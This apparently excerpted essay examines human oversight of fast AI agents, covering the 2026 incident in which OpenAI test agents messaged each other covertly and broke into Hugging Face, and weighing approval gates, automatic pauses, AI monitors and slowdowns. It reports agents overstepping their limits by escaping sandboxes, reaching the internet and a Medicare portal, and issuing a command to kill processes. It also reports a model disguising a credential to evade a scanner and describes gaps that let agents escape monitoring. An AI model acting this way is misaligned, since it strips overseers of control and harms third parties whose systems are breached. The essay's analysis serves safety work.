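The company was also favourable to AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending, so its figures may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain in public, open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent on the rest. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35 per cent of its earlier level, so reviewers may have kept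 up their effort while the amount of code grew faster.

In these projects, about 80 per cent of requests without detectable AI use still received a human review, the same share as in 2024. For accounts that used automated tools to submit hundreds of requests a quarter, the share fell from about half to below 30 per cent.

Other studies disagree about how closely people look at AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person and an AI together close without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that requests from AI agents merge faster than those from people, but that requests from four of the five agents it examined attract more comments. A study by He and colleagues also found that AI-written requests receive slightly more human comments and longer reviews than comparable human-written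 ones. Reviewers who look at AI-written code therefore don't seem to be careless about it, but they have far more of it than they can review.

### Noticing too late

In the summer of 2026, developers were slow to notice that their agents were breaking into other people's computers. Such agents keep acting until somebody finds them, whereas a faulty line of code usually stays as it is.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a security test in which they were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give the following dates:

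| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, and staff on duty decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation and begins repairs |
| 8 July | The agents are communicating and using the internet again |
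| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

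The agents produced far more than a person could follow directly. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's August 2026 report on their behaviour and collaboration. About 700 of them joined the attack. Spending 30 seconds on each message or file would take one person more than 580 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

In another case, on 18 June, agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health-insurance programme for older people. Their developer did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later.

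The dates of these incidents suggest that oversight failed because people did not understand the warnings, rather than because AI is now too fast for humans to oversee. At OpenAI, one team had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. People had ample time to react to both the message in May and the alert in June, but OpenAI says that those who led the response in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant.

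A person needed to read only one of the 70,000 messages to see that something had gone wrong, because the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. Even a coarse statistic of the kind Hutter describes would have helped. In a sense OpenAI had one, because the agents' activity was heavy enough to cause the outage in early July. The outage led to repairs, but not to an understanding of what the agents were doing.

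OpenAI had also run the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's usual safeguards would have recognized the incident as unsafe. If so, the main cause was how the company set up the test. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight and has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Outside investigators could not settle the question of the missed warnings either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

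Better monitoring would not have removed every cause. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of *alignment* (the agents pursued something their developers did not want) as of security. A system that is not inclined to break into other companies' computers is safer even when nobody is monitoring it.

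Speed did matter once the attack was near. Three days after OpenAI began its repairs, the agents had restored what the company had removed, and they broke in three days later. By the time Hugging Face made its announcement, the agents had been inside its systems and moved on to OpenAI's. Staff who understood the danger only on 11 July would have had to act within hours to prevent most of the damage.

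In Wiener's terms, this was ataxia more than paralysis, because OpenAI could stop the tests but went weeks without knowing that it should. It began stopping them the same day it understood what it was looking at.

The faster a failure of this kind unfolds, the less time people have to make up for their mistakes. Suppose the same events had happened 50 times faster, which is more than current agents could manage because they have to wait for other computers. The six weeks between the first human sighting and the break-in would have shrunk to about 20 hours, and the two weeks after the June alert to less than seven hours. An alert that went off at midnight could then have been followed by a break-in before the day shift arrived.

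## Ways of keeping a fast system within human reach

A company that can't count on its night staff to understand an alert in time can require approval before the system acts, stop it automatically, have another AI monitor it, or develop such systems more slowly. All of these options give up some speed for control, but how much speed they give up varies a great deal.

### Asking before acting

An *approval gate* stops a system from taking certain actions until a person approves them. The system can read, think and write drafts at full speed, and waits only when it reaches a gated action. The obvious actions to gate are those that nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing something. Actions that extend the system's own reach, such as obtaining a password or starting more copies of itself, are also worth gating because they make later mistakes more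 harmful.

An incident in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why an AI's work needs a check before it is published. OpenAI was testing a model built for long tasks by having it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

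Approval gates can take away much of a fast system's speed advantage. Suppose a job takes an agent 24 hours and needs ten approvals, each taking ten minutes to arrive. An agent 50 times as fast does the work in 29 minutes but still waits 100 minutes for approvals, so it finishes the job only 12 times as fast. With 100 approvals, it would finish only 2.4 times as fast. Luuk's simulated approvals had a similar effect, slowing the superintelligent researcher proportionally more than the ordinary one.

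People also stop paying attention when they have too much to approve. Many hospital computers warn doctors who prescribe a risky combination of drugs, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such warnings. Doctors were often right to override them, because many didn't matter for the patient, but a doctor who overrides warnings all day may also override one that does matter. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 50 a day sees about one a month, after approving 999 harmless ones. A company therefore gets more protection from a few approval steps that people take seriously than from many that they click through.

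Even careful reviewers can miss harm spread over many steps. In another of OpenAI's examples, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

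A partial answer is to require approval for the result instead of for each step. However an agent obtains a secret file, it has to use some connection to send the file out of the company, and engineers can require approval there. But the agent must not be able to control that approval check. Outside researchers found a way that OpenAI's coding agents could, in principle, bypass safety restrictions and do anything the person running them could do, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

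### Automatic pauses

Approval gates require somebody to list the dangerous actions in advance. An automatic pause starts when there are signs of trouble, such as an unusual number of orders, even if nobody is awake. Financial markets have used such pauses for years, and official investigations describe one case in which a pause helped and another in which a firm had no automatic pause.

The first is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that an investor's program had begun to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Buyers became scarce, and high-speed trading programs passed the contracts among themselves. After the price had fallen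 by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and interest in buying had grown, and the price soon began to recover.

The halt lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to find out what is happening. It probably worked because it interrupted programs that were reacting to one another's sales. It covered only one market, and many individual shares continued to fall. In the 20 minutes around the halt, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments before.

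Knight Capital had no such mechanism in 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, while the eighth still contained an obsolete function. As the servers handled 212 customer orders, the eighth sent out millions of its own, resulting in four million trades in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight's tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people and gave no automatic alerts.

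The two cases are good evidence that an automatic limit can react before people do, and that people in a hurry can make things worse. But none of the software was trying to get past a limit. Knight's program could not have kept its orders just small enough to avoid a halt, moved to another market, or behaved well until staff switched it back on. A system that plans might do any of these, and OpenAI's model had already disguised a credential to get it past a scanner.

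A pause has to stop the system's thinking as well as its actions. Otherwise, a five-second pause gives a system with a speed-up factor of 50 about four minutes to plan its next move, and one with a factor of a million gets 58 days.

OpenAI's oversight arrangements became faster during 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring found something worrying. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both periods ran out, the activity could continue for an hour, longer than Knight's entire disaster. A month later, OpenAI recommended that a serious alert automatically pause the affected training run as well as notify a person, according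 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

By November OpenAI had also built a central "Control Room" that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch for each experiment. In most emergencies, people will probably take far longer than 35 seconds to give the order.

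A sensitive detector will stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest will pause about 109 sessions, 100 of them harmless. Clearing them at five minutes each takes a person about nine hours. The other 9,891 sessions run without waiting, so this takes much less human time than requiring permission for everything.

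Pauses do more harm when the work is urgent. OpenAI warned at Astra's launch that its extra security checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### AI that watches AI

A simple limit on orders or messages will miss most kinds of misbehaviour. TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, reports that an investigator of the Hugging Face attack said people can't keep up with what agents do without help from other AI systems.

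OpenAI's August system monitors models in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can see, and its work as a whole. People see only the most serious cases. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers. On a fixed stock of chips, this would reduce the agents' output by about a sixth, a small loss compared with making every agent wait for a person.

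Monitoring a whole task also helps with the weakness of approval gates, because a monitor that has a record of the earlier steps can detect where they are leading. OpenAI added such a monitor after it paused staff access to its long-running model. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after reviewing it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgement looks generous in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out. A test based on known failures is also weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new one.

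Monitors can catch problems only where someone has installed them. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now monitors its leading models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

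The monitor itself also needs checking. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents, and that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

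If misconduct were spread evenly over that traffic, a monitor that caught 95 per cent of the misconduct in the traffic it checked would catch between 71 and 89 per cent of the total. An agent able to target the gaps could evade detection much more often. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they announced their findings in October.

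A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots are a danger when a company builds its monitors from the same family of models as the agents they watch.

The evidence that monitors rely on may also be getting worse. Current models often write out their reasoning, and this *chain of thought* can show what a model intends before it acts. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's part of the Hugging Face investigation, said the work would have been much harder without the chain of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor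 than that of earlier models.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This drop is less reassuring because Astra has also become harder to monitor.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report on the version after Astra, released in November, which was even better than Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

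An agent has to act to do harm, and it can't hide an action as easily as it can omit a sentence of its reasoning. A company can also test its monitors by planting harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many the monitors catch. Monitoring is therefore the only one of these remedies that can cover all of a fast system's work, but actions that nobody could undo also need gates.

### Slowing development

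Developers can also give themselves more time by delaying the next generation of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this briefly in 2026.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

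Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also delayed by six weeks the *pretraining* of new leading models, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

OpenAI used its eleven-day September pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that other companies also use. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training, and it now trains its leading models without live internet access. The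 pause was long enough to find and fix some flaws, but much too short to solve the problem of models that look for them.

In September, Dario Amodei argued for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over enough computers across the internet to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an informed fear.

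Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous agents by studying them. Today's models do provide such evidence, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same aim. He does not ask companies to stop training. His plan has three steps:

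1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying them.

If the second step limited improvements in efficiency, it would act on the weaker of the two returns in most of Tadepalli's simulations.

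According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Amodei wants exemptions from antitrust rules, which might forbid competitors from coordinating their pace, but Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption before they act.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help a leading company stay ahead, so its proposals need outside scrutiny even if its fears are sincere. Embedded evaluators would provide some scrutiny, but it can be limited. In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only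 a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied that the industry does not need to slow down together, pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a product without an agreement, as Meta did, but it may lose customers to less careful rivals. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively.

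President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. There is a serious argument for this position. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones and slowed down by a year, they would fall behind and have less influence over how anyone builds the most powerful systems. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this to happen soon. He also reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, which suggests that the third step will be very hard. The Trump administration has instead supported outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down.

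Delay would also cause deaths if AI does speed up medicine. Amodei himself raises this objection from personal experience, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He answers that progress would still seem fast. That answer is reasonable if the slowdown applies mainly to the most capable general systems and researchers can keep using existing models, but some patients could still die waiting for a treatment that a later model would have found.

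On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a conditional slowdown in which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and its main attraction is that the developer must show that continuing is safe, rather than wait for someone else to show that it isn't.

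OpenAI admits it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has studied. Its guidelines cover training but not deployment. In November it said its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases. That same month it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement. The pauses and reviews of 2026 have therefore delayed more capable systems by weeks or months, without changing the direction of development.

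By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect what a model gains from reasoning step by step. Perplexity also doesn't measure speed, so a model could stay within such a limit and still run a thousand times faster than a person.

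### Running the system more slowly

A developer could limit speed directly. Larger batches already slow each copy of a model and make its tokens cheaper, but the savings tempt developers to run more copies. One agent at 50 times human speed and 50 agents at human speed both produce 50 days of work every day, and people have to check all of it. Slower agents give people more time to react to any one chain of events, but only a limit on total output reduces the amount of work to review.

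The operator could also let the system think quickly and restrict only what it does. A company might hold every proposed change until its reviewers come to work, for example, or allow each agent ten outside messages an hour. The agents could use the wait to check their own work. Such a rule would matter little if a report isn't due until the next morning, but it would seriously delay an agent that needs hundreds of replies to finish a job.

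Many developers and customers have good reason to refuse even that limit. Bensinger reports that OpenAI promoted Astra partly on its speed, claiming it cut a job search from five hours to under three minutes. An AI company that slowed its research agents would risk falling behind a rival that didn't. People who defend computer networks have a stronger reason, because attackers would ignore the limit. Monitors also have to be fast, or they would fall behind the agents they watch.

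A system with a goal of its own might work around a speed limit. An OpenAI model spent an hour escaping its restrictions just to post a contest result, so engineers should enforce the limit in the machines that run the model, where the model can't change it. An inspector could then count tokens and outside actions per hour, which is much easier than measuring intelligence. Exemptions for monitoring and network defence would be harder to police, since a company could claim that almost any fast agent serves one of those purposes.
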